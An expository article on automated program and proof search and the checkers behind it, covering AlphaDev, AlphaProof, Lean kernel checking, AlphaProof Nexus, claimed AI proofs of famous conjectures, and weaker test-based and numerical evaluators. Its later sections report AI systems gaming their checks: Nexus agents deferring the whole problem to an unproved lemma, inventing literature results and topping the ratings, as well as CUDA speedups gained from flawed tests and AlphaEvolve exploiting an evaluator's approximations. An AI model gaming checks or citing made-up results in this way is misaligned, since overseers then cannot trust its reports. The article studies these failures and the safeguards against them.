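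The tests with equal numbers are needed too, even for some programs whose conditional moves react only to "less" or "greater". *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels* (Ullrich and Hack, 2024) argues that testing the orderings without ties is enough for all such programs, and tests only those, but there are counterexamples. Suppose a spare register holds a copy of the third number, and the program overwrites it with the first number if the first is less than the second, or with the second if the first is greater. The register then holds the smaller of the two, unless they are equal, in which case it still holds the third number. A sorting routine built on this step can pass all six tests without ties and then turn 1, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 2.

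### A shortcut for longer inputs

The number of orderings rises to 4,683 for six numbers, 47,293 for seven and 545,835 for eight, which is too many to test after every move. For these sizes, Mankowitz and colleagues adapted an older result about sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of compare-and-swap steps, each putting two elements in order. If it correctly sorts every input made only of 0s and 1s, it will correctly sort any other input too.

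That result does not apply to machine code in which comparing and moving are separate instructions. Their supplement gives a 26-instruction program that sorts all 16 sequences of four 0s and 1s but turns 4, 3, 2, 1 into 2, 2, 3, 4. A search rewarded only for passing the 0–1 tests could have produced a program like this.

Mankowitz and colleagues fixed this by restricting the search. AlphaDev may add a conditional move only if, on every 0–1 input where the preceding comparison found two equal values, both registers in the move hold that same value. They prove that the 0–1 tests are enough for programs that obey this rule, which reduces the number of tests to 64, 128 and 256. The rule may also exclude some shorter, correct programs.

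### The missing instruction

The usual routine for sorting three numbers performs three compare-and-swaps. Each takes four instructions: one to copy a value to a spare register, one to compare, and two conditional moves. With three more instructions to load the numbers and three to store them, the routine has 18, while AlphaDev's has 17.

For numbers A, B and C, both versions follow the same plan:

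1. Compare B with C. Call the smaller one lo and the larger one hi.
2. Compare A with hi. The larger is the third number of the output. Call the smaller one m.
3. Compare m with lo. The smaller comes first in the output and the larger comes second.

The usual code makes a second copy of m before step 3, because swapping two values overwrites one of them. AlphaDev's version leaves out this copy and computes the smallest number using A, which is still in a register, instead of m. justine (2023) prints the assembly code with the deleted line marked.

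The program finds the same smallest number whether it uses A or m. The two differ only when A is larger than hi, in which case m is hi. Step 1 guarantees that lo is no larger than hi, so lo is then the smallest number either way. Mankowitz and colleagues express this as a formula: if B ≤ C, then min(A, B, C) = min(A, B).

Without step 1, the shortcut would be wrong. Given A = 3, B = 2 and C = 1, the shortened steps would output 2, 2, 3 and lose the 1. A checker that looked only at the last two steps would have to reject them. According to Ullrich and Hack, the standard compiler techniques for removing copies can't find this improvement, because it depends on a fact about minimums and maximums. AlphaDev didn't need to use that fact, because the tests run the whole program and show that it still works without the copy.

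A second trick saves an instruction in the same way when sorting eight numbers. Earlier steps guarantee that D is at least min(A, C), so a later step can ignore D.

### Instruction counts and speed

The table gives the shortest programs that AlphaDev found and the human-written versions that Mankowitz and colleagues compared them with. The time savings come from separate measurements. For fixed lengths, they are ranges over three processors and three number types, measured against the old code in libc++, LLVM's C++ standard library. For variable lengths, they are for programs that AlphaDev found when trained for speed, measured against the human-written versions.

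| Routine | Instructions, AlphaDev | Instructions, human | Running time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort 3 | 17 | 18 | 49–67% |
| Sort 4 | 28 | 28 | 57–75% |
| Sort 5 | 42 | 46 | 59–79% |
| Sort up to 3 | 21 | 33 | 4% |
| Sort up to 4 | 37 | 66 | 5% |
| Sort up to 5 | 63 | 115 | 6% |

AlphaDev also saved three instructions for six numbers, two for seven and one for eight.

Most of the speedup over libc++ came from replacing branches with conditional moves, as the four-element row shows. AlphaDev saved no instructions there compared with the best known sorting network, yet its code took less than half as long as the old library code. The old code used branches, which are slow when the processor guesses wrongly which way they will go. Programmers already knew how to avoid them. Codish, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues (2015), in *Applying Sorting Networks to Synthesize Optimized Sorting Libraries*,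 had used branchless code from sorting networks for the small cases in Quicksort and measured significant speedups.

On long arrays the gain nearly disappears, because the small sorts are only part of the work. Mankowitz and colleagues reported a gain of about 1.7% for more than 250,000 elements. Their detailed results for 262,144 elements range from 2.8% faster to 1.2% slower. The 1.2% slowdown was for floating-point numbers on an Intel Skylake processor. *Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance by Utilizing Alphadev's Sorting Networks* (2025) found a similar pattern for quicksort on random arrays. The best configuration ran about 1.25 times as fast at 10,000 elements and gained less on longer arrays.

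### Into the standard library

The team translated the routines from machine code into C++ to add them to libc++. For five numbers, they used a 43-instruction version because it gave better C++ code. The translation needed its own check because the exhaustive tests had covered the original machine code, not the machine code a compiler produces from the C++. The ordering argument still helps, since the C++ version also only compares and copies.

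marcogelmi (2022), in *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5*, submitted the patch to LLVM's reviewers. One of them reported checking the sorting logic. Another summed up the change by saying that the improvements basically came from conditional moves replacing branches, and marcogelmi did not dispute it. The patch covers only ordinary numeric types. When marcogelmi tried it on a type for numbers that may be absent, the compiler didn't produce conditional moves, and sorting four elements became 14% slower on an ARM processor.

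LLVM accepted the patch, the first change to these routines in over a decade. In 2024, LLVM's *Simplify the implementation of std::sort a bit* reorganized the code but kept the branchless sorts. Developers reverted that cleanup in September because it seemed to slow down sorting small inputs, then restored it in October because it also fixed a slowdown on larger ones. A copy of the file that Code Browser indexed in 2026 still has the branchless routines.

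### How good are the routines?

The tests proved only correctness. Mankowitz and colleagues also wrote that no program shorter than 17 instructions sorts three numbers, and that they had proved this by brute force, enumerating about 10³² programs over more than three days. Neri (2023) replied with two shorter programs in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*.

The first program has 14 instructions and a loop. It puts the first two numbers in order. If the second and third are then out of order, it swaps them and starts again. The second program has 15 instructions and no jumps. It combines the results of three comparisons into an index, then uses that index to find each number's correct position from a table.

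The 15-instruction routine has an error that the 13 tests can miss. Neri declares the inputs as signed integers, but three of the instructions read a flag that gives the result of an unsigned comparison. Read as unsigned, −1 is the largest possible number, so the routine turns −1, 0, 1 into 0, 1, −1. It passes all 13 ordering tests if they use only non-negative numbers such as 0, 1 and 2. The routine doesn't meet the condition of the ordering argument, because it compares its inputs using a different ordering from the one in the specification.

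*Faster Sorting Beyond DeepMind's AlphaDev* (2023), a report by the company mimicry, describes a table-based sorting routine that takes 14 instructions for unsigned numbers and 17 for signed ones. Using instructions that process several values at once, mimicry needed only nine.

So the claim about 17 instructions is false as written, because it doesn't say which instructions count. Ullrich and Hack confirmed a narrower version, for programs made only of comparisons, plain moves and moves conditional on "less" or "greater", not counting the instructions that load and store the numbers. Their exhaustive search found a minimum of 11 instructions for three numbers and 20 for four. Adding the loads and stores gives 17 and 28, the same as AlphaDev's counts. Leaving out ties doesn't undermine these minimums, because any program that fails the easier test would also fail one that included ties. The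 comparison with AlphaDev isn't exact, though, because its routines also use moves conditional on "less or equal" and "greater or equal". Neither team proved a minimum for five numbers.

The shortest program is not always the fastest. Ullrich and Hack found 5,602 programs of minimum length for sorting three numbers and timed them all. On their benchmark, the fastest took 5.8 milliseconds, the slowest took 10.9 and AlphaDev's took 6.7. Neri's third routine, written in plain C++, ran 1.06 to 1.29 times as fast as AlphaDev's in Neri's tests, even though recent compilers turn it into 18 instructions. In Ullrich and Hack's tests, the best of Neri's routines was slightly slower than AlphaDev's when timed alone but slightly faster inside quicksort and mergesort. Differences this small depend on the processor and the benchmark.

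Ullrich and Hack also showed that sorting a few numbers doesn't require a neural network. Their search extends partial programs one instruction at a time and merges those that have the same effect on every ordering. On what they call a standard notebook, it found routines for three, four and five numbers in 97 milliseconds, 2.4 seconds and 11 minutes. They give AlphaDev's times as 6 minutes, 30 minutes and about 17 hours on specialized hardware. Their fastest settings may discard some of the shortest programs, but the result still seriously challenges the idea that these routines needed deep reinforcement learning. None of these replies reports an input that AlphaDev's routines sort wrongly.

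### Decoding and hashing

AlphaDev's other results lack the same guarantee. One is a decoder for VarInt, a compact format for storing integers, that runs about three times as fast as the human-written version on single values. The old decoder defines the right output for every input, but Mankowitz and colleagues rewarded AlphaDev for decoding 80 test inputs that cover common uses. The new decoder does arithmetic on the bits it reads, so the ordering argument doesn't apply, and success on 80 inputs does not prove success on the rest. An equivalence checker like those used for superoptimizers could in principle determine whether the two decoders always agree.

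For hashing, it is harder to say what a checker should prove. A hash function turns data, such as a user name, into a number that a program uses to find the related record. It must always give the same number for the same data. A function that always returns 0 meets that requirement and is extremely fast, but it sends every record to the same place, so the number doesn't help the program find the right one.

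A good hash function also avoids collisions, in which two pieces of data get the same number. A specification can't forbid collisions altogether, because there are 2¹²⁸ possible 16-byte inputs and only 2⁶⁴ possible 64-bit outputs. People want few collisions among the data that programs will actually store, but nobody can list that data in advance. An exact specification could require the new function to match the old one's outputs, but that would rule out faster functions that spread the data equally well in a different way.

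Mankowitz and colleagues suggest optimizing hash functions for both speed and few collisions. The number of collisions depends on the test data. An anonymous commenter on Hacker News made this objection about standard test suites for hash functions, arguing that a function trained on the test cases will pass them, but people can always find other values on which it does badly.

DeepMind announced in *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms* (Mankowitz and Michi, 2023) that AlphaDev had found a hashing algorithm that was 30% faster for inputs of 9 to 16 bytes, and that Abseil, an open-source code library, had released it. The announcement gives no collision counts and doesn't name the tests the function passed. The function may well be excellent, but the evidence for that has to come from measuring it on chosen data and from using it.

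## AlphaProof and its successors: search over proofs checked by a kernel

Thirteen tests could prove AlphaDev's three-element sort correct because every possible input follows one of 13 patterns. Most theorems cover infinitely many cases that can't be reduced to a few tests, so a system has to output a proof to settle one. AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, so a machine can check every step.

### How Lean checks a proof

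Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant. In many programming languages, every expression has a type, the kind of thing it is. The expression 7 has the type "whole number", and a function that returns the length of a text has the type "text → whole number". In Lean, a mathematical statement is also a type, and a proof of it is an expression, or term, of that type. If the statement is false, no such term exists.

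Here is a theorem with its proof, in three lines:

```lean
theorem swap_pair (P Q : Prop) : P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P := by
  intro h
  exact ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The first line states that for any two propositions P and Q, if "P and Q" is true then "Q and P" is true. As a type, P ∧ Q contains pairs of a proof of P followed by a proof of Q, and the arrow stands for functions. A proof of the theorem is therefore a function that takes such a pair and returns it in the opposite order.

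The other two lines are tactics, small programs that build the term one step at a time. Between steps, Lean displays a tactic state, which lists the facts available so far and the goals still to prove. The tactic `intro h` assumes a proof of P ∧ Q and names it h, which leaves the goal Q ∧ P. The tactic `exact` then supplies a pair made of the second part of h and the first part of h. No goals remain, and the finished term is

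`fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩`

The kernel checks this term. Since h has type P ∧ Q, h.2 has type Q and h.1 has type P, so the pair has type Q ∧ P, as the theorem requires. If the last line were `exact ⟨h.1, h.2⟩`, the pair would contain a proof of P where the theorem needs a proof of Q, and Lean would reject it. The kernel checks long proofs with the same kind of rules.

In the AlphaProof paper, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) prove the same theorem with a different tactic, which simplifies the goal automatically. Some tactics do much more, such as `linarith`, which looks for proofs of linear inequalities. Nobody has to trust a tactic, because a sound kernel will reject any bad term it builds.

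Lean's `sorry` tactic closes any goal without proving it. Mathematicians use it to outline a proof and fill in the steps later. Lean compiles such a file with only a warning, so a file that compiles doesn't necessarily prove its theorem. `sorry` relies on a special axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and a checker can list the axioms that a proof uses. AlphaProof's final check runs Lean on a file with the full statement and proof, then confirms that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. The remaining risk is a bug in the kernel itself.

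### Translating a million problems

AlphaProof treats proving as a one-player game, much as AlphaDev treated programming. A position is a tactic state and a move is a tactic, which the system writes as text. The system loses one point for each tactic, so shorter proofs score higher. The game ends when Lean verifies a complete proof or the computing budget runs out.

AlphaProof needed a huge supply of statements to practise on because each theorem is a new starting position, whereas every game of chess starts from the same one. People had written far fewer problems in Lean than in ordinary language, so Hubert and colleagues produced more Lean statements by autoformalization, the machine translation of informal mathematics into a formal language.

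AlphaProof's developers began with about 2,500 problems that experts had formalized by hand, and used them to train a version of the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro to translate problems into Lean. To improve the model, they had it translate problems that experts had already formalized, and used AlphaProof to try to prove each translation equivalent to the expert's version. Translations that passed became new training examples, which brought the total to about 70,000. The model then turned about one million problems into about 80 million Lean statements, producing many versions of each problem.

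Many of those versions were probably wrong. A panel of Lean experts checked one translation for each of 50 Olympiad problems and judged 60% of them correct. The rate was 81.3% for algebra and 33.3% for combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

### The network and the tree

AlphaProof's neural network has 3 billion parameters. It first trained on code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 examples from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Each example paired a tactic state with the tactic a human author used there. Given a new state, the network suggests tactics and estimates how many more the proof will need.

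A tree search like AlphaDev's tries out the suggestions. When it reaches a state it has not yet expanded, it samples six tactics from the network and runs them in Lean. It discards any that fail and merges any that lead to the same state. AlphaProof keeps a single tree for the whole attempt and never commits to a tactic, whereas AlphaDev chose one instruction after each search.

To decide which branch to follow, the search picks the tactic a in state s with the highest value of

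Q(s, a) + c(s) · π(a | s)^(1/τ) · √N(s) / (N(s, a) + 1)

Here Q is 0.99^(T−1), where T is the estimated number of tactics needed to finish the proof. Q equals 1 when one tactic is needed and falls to about 0.5 when 70 are needed. N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried the tactic, N(s) is the total for all tactics in the state, and c(s) is a factor that grows slowly with the number of visits. The second term therefore favours tactics that the search has tried less often. The network's probability for the tactic, π, has little effect in this formula, because Hubert and colleagues set τ to 200. Raising a probability of 1% to the power 1/200 gives 0.977, and raising 50% to the same power gives 0.997. The network's probabilities matter mainly when the search samples new tactics, because they determine which ones enter the tree.

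Unlike a move in an ordinary game, a tactic can split a goal into several subgoals that must all be proved. For example, proving "Q and P" becomes proving Q and proving P. AlphaProof scores such a state by its longest branch and directs the search to the subgoal that looks hardest. This makes sense because work on the easier subgoals is wasted if the hardest one can't be proved.

Some of the resulting proofs are very short. One problem from the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad gives four positive numbers in descending order, a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d, that add up to 1, and asks for a proof that

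(a + 2b + 3c + 4d) · aᵃ · bᵇ · cᶜ · dᵈ < 1

AlphaProof's proof has two steps. The first cites a Mathlib theorem that compares geometric and arithmetic means. The second calls a tactic for nonlinear inequalities with a list of hints, including the cubes of a − b, b − c, c − d and 1 − a. The proof includes no explanation of why those cubes help, and the kernel can check it without one.

### Why wrong statements can still teach

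During training, AlphaProof randomly chooses whether to try to prove a statement or disprove it by proving its negation. If Lean verifies the result, the steps become training data for the network. Failed attempts add no training data, but the system gives a statement a larger budget after each failure. It drops a statement once it has disproved it. This phase took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to running 4,000 of Google's neural-network chips (TPUs) for 20 days. By the end, AlphaProof had proved or disproved all but a fraction of the statements.

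Faulty translations are still usable because AlphaProof can disprove statements as well as prove them. Suppose the problem is to prove that x + 1/x ≥ 2 for every positive number x, and the translator leaves out the word "positive". The Lean statement is now false, since x = −1 gives −2. AlphaProof can validly disprove it with that example. The network learns how to find a counterexample, which is useful even though the statement doesn't match the original problem. As Hubert and colleagues point out, any well-formed statement is a valid target for the system to prove or disprove.

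A bad translation in training mostly wastes computing time. AlphaProof learns little from a statement that comes out trivial, but it soon proves the statement repeatedly and then almost never returns to it.

The same mistranslation matters, however, if someone wants to know whether the original inequality holds, because disproving the altered statement doesn't show whether the inequality is true for positive numbers. An error can also make a statement too easy to prove. If a translation assumes both x > 0 and x < 0, everything follows from the contradiction, so AlphaProof could prove the inequality or its opposite, and the kernel would be right to accept either proof. Hubert and colleagues found false statements and contradictory assumptions in miniF2F, a widely used set of school competition problems, and corrected them before measuring AlphaProof's performance.

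### Practising on variants of one problem

When an ordinary search fails, AlphaProof can train further on the problem at hand, which Hubert and colleagues call test-time reinforcement learning. Gemini writes variants of the target problem, such as special cases, generalizations and possible intermediate steps. It uses promising variants to write more, until there are hundreds of thousands. A copy of AlphaProof then runs the usual training loop on the variants and the target together and stops when it has proved the target.

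Like the training statements, the variants do not have to be correct, because they only provide practice and the target statement stays fixed throughout.

The table shows the share of problems solved at different levels of average compute per problem. The Olympiad set contains 258 past non-geometry problems, and the Putnam set contains 189 problems from an undergraduate competition.

| Method and budget per problem | miniF2F | Olympiad | Putnam |
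|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Tree search, 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The gains are large, but the results in the last row took 1,000 times as much computing as those in the second. Even with that much computing, AlphaProof solved only 20.3% of the combinatorics problems in the Olympiad set, compared with 75.7% of the number theory problems.

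### The 2024 Olympiad

AlphaProof's first public test was the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each. Hubert and colleagues froze the system before the organizers released the problems. Lean experts then formalized the five non-geometry problems by hand. The independent judges had agreed to this because they wanted to test whether the system could solve formal problems, not translate them. One combinatorics problem was so awkward to state in Lean that the experts had not managed it by the end of the first day.

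Experts gave careful attention to the five target statements, while nobody could have read the 80 million training statements. This division of work is sensible given the consequences of an error in each case. In a side experiment, the automatic translator correctly formalized three of the five, the same three that AlphaProof went on to solve.

Some of the problems required an answer as well as a proof, for example "find all functions such that...". Gemini proposed 500 candidate answers for each of these, and AlphaProof tried for up to ten minutes to disprove each candidate. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to Problem 1 and 98% of those to Problem 2, but only 7% of those to Problem 6, which just five human contestants solved.

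AlphaProof needed two to three days of training on variants of each of the three problems it solved, while students get two sessions of four and a half hours for the whole contest. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem within 19 seconds of receiving its formal version, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. After the kernel had accepted AlphaProof's proofs, the mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers marked them under the contest's rules and gave them full marks. The two systems' combined score was 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal.

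### AlphaProof Nexus: what the agent may edit

By 2026, general-purpose language models could write long Lean proofs themselves. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind framework that applies such models to open research problems.

The user supplies a Lean file that contains the target theorem, with `sorry` in place of a proof. Markers show which regions the agent may edit. In some regions it can add definitions, intermediate lemmas and proof steps. In others it can only fill in a value. The agent cannot edit the rest of the file, including the theorem's statement. Otherwise it could replace a hard theorem with an easy one and prove that.

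Markers alone wouldn't stop an agent from doing this, so the framework also runs a validator called SafeVerify. It compares the finished file with the original theorem and rejects the result if the agent has changed the statement or added an axiom. If the check fails, the agent has to go back to its previous version.

The regions for values let an agent search for an object and a proof about it at the same time. In one optimization problem, the user fixed how fast a method had to converge and left its step-size schedule open. The agent found a new schedule and proved that it met the requirement. The result improved on the best published bound.

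For yes-or-no questions, the theorem has the form "answer if and only if X", and the agent replaces "answer" with True or False. But an agent could also fill this value region with X itself, making the theorem "X if and only if X", which is trivially true and doesn't answer the question. A person therefore has to check what the agent filled in. In Tsoukalas and colleagues' printed example, the agent wrote False and proved the resulting theorem.

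The simplest agent is a loop around Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model edits the file, Lean reports any errors, and the model tries again. If a session ends with holes left in the proof, the model leaves notes in the file for the next session. Several copies run independently, and the search ends when one of them produces a complete proof.

A more elaborate agent keeps a shared collection of partial proofs, or sketches, and can pass individual subgoals to AlphaProof. Lean only accepts or rejects a whole proof, which doesn't help the agent choose between two unfinished sketches. So a cheaper language model ranks the sketches by how promising they look, and the system converts the rankings into Elo ratings, like those used in chess. Agents mostly continue from highly rated sketches, but as in STOKE, the score only guides the search.

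### Open problems

Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the elaborate agent on 353 problems from a catalogue of more than 1,200 that Paul Erdős and his collaborators had posed. The 353 were all the problems that volunteers had formalized in Lean at the time, so nobody chose them because they were easy for the agent, although problems that are easy to formalize may also be easier to solve this way. The agent solved nine, for a few hundred dollars each. Experts on the team confirmed that each of the nine Lean statements matched the original question. The runs also exposed some wrongly formalized problems.

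One of the nine dates from 1970. It asks for an infinite set of whole numbers in which no element divides the sum of two larger ones, but which still contains at least some fixed multiple of √N numbers up to N, for every large N. The agent built the set from widely separated blocks:

- Each block has its own odd prime p. Every number in the block is a multiple of p, and every number in a later block leaves remainder 1 when divided by p.
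- Within a block, the largest number is at most 1.1 times the smallest.

Suppose a is in one block, and b and c are larger elements of the set. If b or c is in a later block, b + c leaves remainder 1 or 2 when divided by p. So p does not divide b + c, and neither does a, which is a multiple of p. If all three are in the same block, b + c is more than 2a but at most 2.2a, so a can't divide it.

The published version of the agent's proof is longer in the second case. It deduces that b + c would have to equal 2a, then rules this out by building the blocks so that no three numbers in them are evenly spaced. This construction is unnecessary, because b + c cannot equal 2a when b and c are both larger than a. The kernel accepts any valid proof, even one with unnecessary steps. People who saw the result also noticed that a small change to a construction in the original 1970 paper would have answered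 the question. The agent's proof still solves a problem that had been open for 56 years, but the problem was easier than its age suggests.

The team also tried conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). Gemini chose 500 conjectures and translated them into Lean, but a software update broke eight, leaving 492. The agent first had to prove that the formal definition of each sequence produced the right first few terms, as a safeguard against bad translations. It proved 44 conjectures that, on manual review, were correctly formalized and previously unproved.

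Tsoukalas and colleagues later ran the simple agent on the nine Erdős problems that the elaborate agent had solved, and it solved all nine. The simple agent cost two to five times as much on two of the problems, but about half as much on the rest. Because the nine were chosen from the elaborate agent's successes, the comparison could not show whether the simple agent can solve problems that the elaborate one cannot. Neither AlphaProof on its own nor the simple agent with smaller language models solved any of the nine. Most of the progress since 2024 seems to have come from better general models.

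### Sketches that looked finished

The agent failed on 344 of the 353 Erdős problems. Tsoukalas and colleagues read the sketches with the highest Elo ratings from a random sample of these failures and found two recurring faults.

Often, the agent moved the whole difficulty of the problem into one lemma that nearly restated the target theorem, left `sorry` as the lemma's proof, and then easily derived the theorem from the lemma. It did this even when explicitly told not to. In other sketches, the agent left lemmas unproved and described them as established results from the mathematical literature, but inspection showed that it had made these results up.

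The rating model's instructions said that leaving out a proof's core insight was unacceptable, but sketches that did so still ranked at the top. This is gaming of the ratings, which served as the check. The evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because every sketch of an unsolved problem has a gap somewhere and the raters had to rank one of them first.

None of these sketches counted as a proof. The final check rejects any file containing `sorry`, whether the missing step is routine or the entire problem, and citing an invented theorem doesn't supply the missing step. In a proof written in ordinary language, an expert would have had to catch both faults. The agent could waste time because of misleading ratings, but they couldn't make the check accept a false theorem.

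### Famous conjectures

Later in 2026, AI systems began to settle some of the best-known questions in mathematics, with Lean used to check the proofs. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Science Blog to Showcase AI-Driven Discoveries* (2026) reports that in September an internal OpenAI system resolved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. Thakker's *Lean 4 Formal Proofs* (2026) reports that the Lean verification took 17 hours and, for comparison, cites an older estimate of 40 hours' work to formalize one textbook page.

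On October 26, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge posed in 1991. Roughly, the conjecture is that waves can focus very sharply only for a short time. Mathematicians had proved it in two dimensions in 2019. The new proof covers every dimension and also settles two other central conjectures, the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture, because both follow from local smoothing.

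*OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026) reports that OpenAI had the proof in ordinary mathematical language on October 18 and a complete Lean version the next day. AlphaProof and the Nexus agents instead worked in Lean from the start and used its feedback to guide their search. The kernel gives the same guarantee about the finished proof in both cases.

The same announcement included a Lean-checked disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the widely held belief that deciding whether a Boolean formula can be satisfied, as a SAT solver does, must take exponential time in the worst case. Researchers had used the hypothesis in hundreds of papers to argue that other problems are hard. 杨 adds that turning the result into practical algorithms will take much more research. OpenAI called its manuscripts "raw research data" and asked outside experts to organize the effort to understand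 them.

Some releases make it easy to see exactly what Lean has checked. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a release that lists twelve main theorems, with the name and location of each in the Lean code and the axioms it uses. Anyone who wants to check the translation can read twelve statements instead of 249 pages.

The most extreme case so far is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that limits how irregularly the prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that there was no paper, only a four-page note and the Lean code. The code was about 17 million lines long. According to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news,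 2026), two organizations behind Lean and its library, the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, endorsed the proof the next day.

Nobody could have read 17 million lines in a day. The endorsement rested on four checks that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had proposed for AI-written proofs eight days before the announcement. 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026) describes how the proof passed them:

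1. **The statement is right.** Alpöge had proved the version of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, which Lean experts and number theorists had examined many times.
2. **The code compiles.** This takes about 100 GB of memory. Dozens of people reported success, and the proof files they exported were identical.
3. **Nothing in the code changes the meaning of the statement.** An altered definition or an extra axiom could hide among millions of lines. Checkers therefore restated the hypothesis in a separate file that imported only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was the same one.
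4. **The result does not depend on one kernel.** Several kernels, written independently, checked the exported proof, a file of 61.6 GB. One of them, nanoda, accepted it in under 28 minutes.

Only the first check depends on people understanding the mathematics, and it concerns a definition that they had studied long before the proof existed.

Most new results need new statements. On December 4, OpenAI released a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. It had found a space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure, meaning a different notion of which functions on it are smooth. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), Lean accepted the central theorem, which concerns one such space and is enough to disprove the conjecture. The six accompanying papers also claim that infinitely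 many such spaces exist, which the accepted theorem doesn't cover.

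## Checkers weaker than proof: tests, numerical evaluators and judges

Many strong searches use checks that can accept a wrong answer. If soundness is what keeps wrong answers out of proof search, similar searches should return wrong answers when the check is unsound.

The weaker checks have a rough order of strength. Bounded verification proves that an output is right up to some limit. Random tests show that it is right on the inputs tried. A numerical evaluator approximates a score, and a language-model judge generates an assessment of the output.

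### Limits and random tests

Suppose a bounded checker checks that two programs for adding up a list agree on every list of up to eight numbers. It will accept a program that adds only the first eight numbers. That program needs no loop, so it would do well in a search for fast programs. But the user knows exactly which inputs the proof covers, and can run the program only on those or raise the limit.

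Random tests have no such boundary. A program that is wrong on a tenth of all inputs passes 32 random tests with probability 0.9³², or about 3.4%, so if a search tries a million such programs, about 34,000 will pass on average.

STOKE's floating-point mode has to rely on something weaker than proof. Floating-point numbers are a computer's approximations to real numbers, and most operations on them round the result. Even adding three numbers in a different order can change the last digit, so a demand for identical output rules out many improvements. The user instead sets an allowed error η, measured in units in the last place (ulps), the gap between neighbouring floating-point numbers. For an original program f and a rewrite R, the requirement becomes

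|f(x) − R(x)| ≤ η ulps, for every input x.

STOKE tests this bound but doesn't prove it. It takes random steps through the possible inputs, searching for the one with the largest error. A single input with an error above η is enough to reject the rewrite. If the search finds none, the true maximum may still be larger than any error the search found.

Such a search works best when the error rises gradually towards its peak. If an error occurs at only one isolated input, nearby inputs give no hint of it. Schaap (2022), in *Evaluating Stochastic Floating-Point Superoptimization with STOKE*, found such an error while using random test cases. The function was a floating-point version of the sign function that Massalin optimized. STOKE's rewrite should have returned 0 at zero, but it returned −1 in one of the five runs and 1 in the other four. Only two of the 2⁶⁴ possible inputs represent zero,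 so random tests would almost never include it. The rewrites weren't measurably faster either.

Another of Schaap's functions adds up evenly spaced numbers. One run made it a line shorter, but the new version could loop forever. Schaap blames floating-point rounding, but the printed code has a simpler fault. With two or more steps, it never meets its exit condition. It still gives the right answer when the number of steps is zero or negative, because the loop doesn't run, and that may explain how it passed the tests. About half of random 32-bit step counts are negative, and most of the others would make the original program loop more than a hundred million times, so the test generator may have dropped them.

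### Speedups that were not real

Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer, presented in February 2025, used language models to write faster routines for graphics processors in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. (Programmers call these routines kernels, but they are unrelated to Lean's kernel.) It translated neural-network operations from PyTorch, a widely used library, into CUDA and searched for faster versions. As in superoptimization, the original code defined the right answer, but the system used tests instead of an equivalence checker.

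Some of the reported speedups came from flaws in the evaluation. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), which *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) lists as the revised version of the original paper, attributes these speedups to badly designed tasks and narrow verification. Tests that use only one input size, for example, will accept a routine that works only at that size. If a task gives nearly the same answer for every test input, a routine can skip most of the calculation and still pass.

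The revised paper introduced robust-kbench, which tests each routine in a variety of settings. Later projects added other defences. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes a workflow in which agents can edit only the routine, not the test program, the data or the reference code. *CUDA Agent* (2026), which notes the hacking in Sakana's work, replaces the measured speedup with a reward of −1, 1, 2 or 3, so even an absurd speedup earns at most 3. Even with these precautions, a routine may fail on an input that nobody tested.

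### AlphaEvolve and its evaluators

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses a language model to edit programs. An evaluator runs and scores each new version, and the better ones become starting points for further edits. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied it to 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. Most involve finding an object, such as a function or a set of points, that makes some quantity as large or as small as possible. Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited flaws in the set-up instead of solving the problem.

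It appeared in the first problem they tried, which asks for a function f that maximizes

(minimum over 0 ≤ t ≤ 1 of ∫ f(x) f(x + t) dx) / (∫ |f(x)| dx)².

Mathematicians had proved that this ratio can't exceed 0.411. But the evaluator approximated the integrals numerically, and AlphaEvolve, which could propose any function, always ended up with a very irregular one that exploited the approximation to score above that limit. For example, an evaluator that samples a function at 1,000 points doesn't measure it between them. If much of f's mass lies there, the evaluator can underestimate the denominator and so overstate the ratio.

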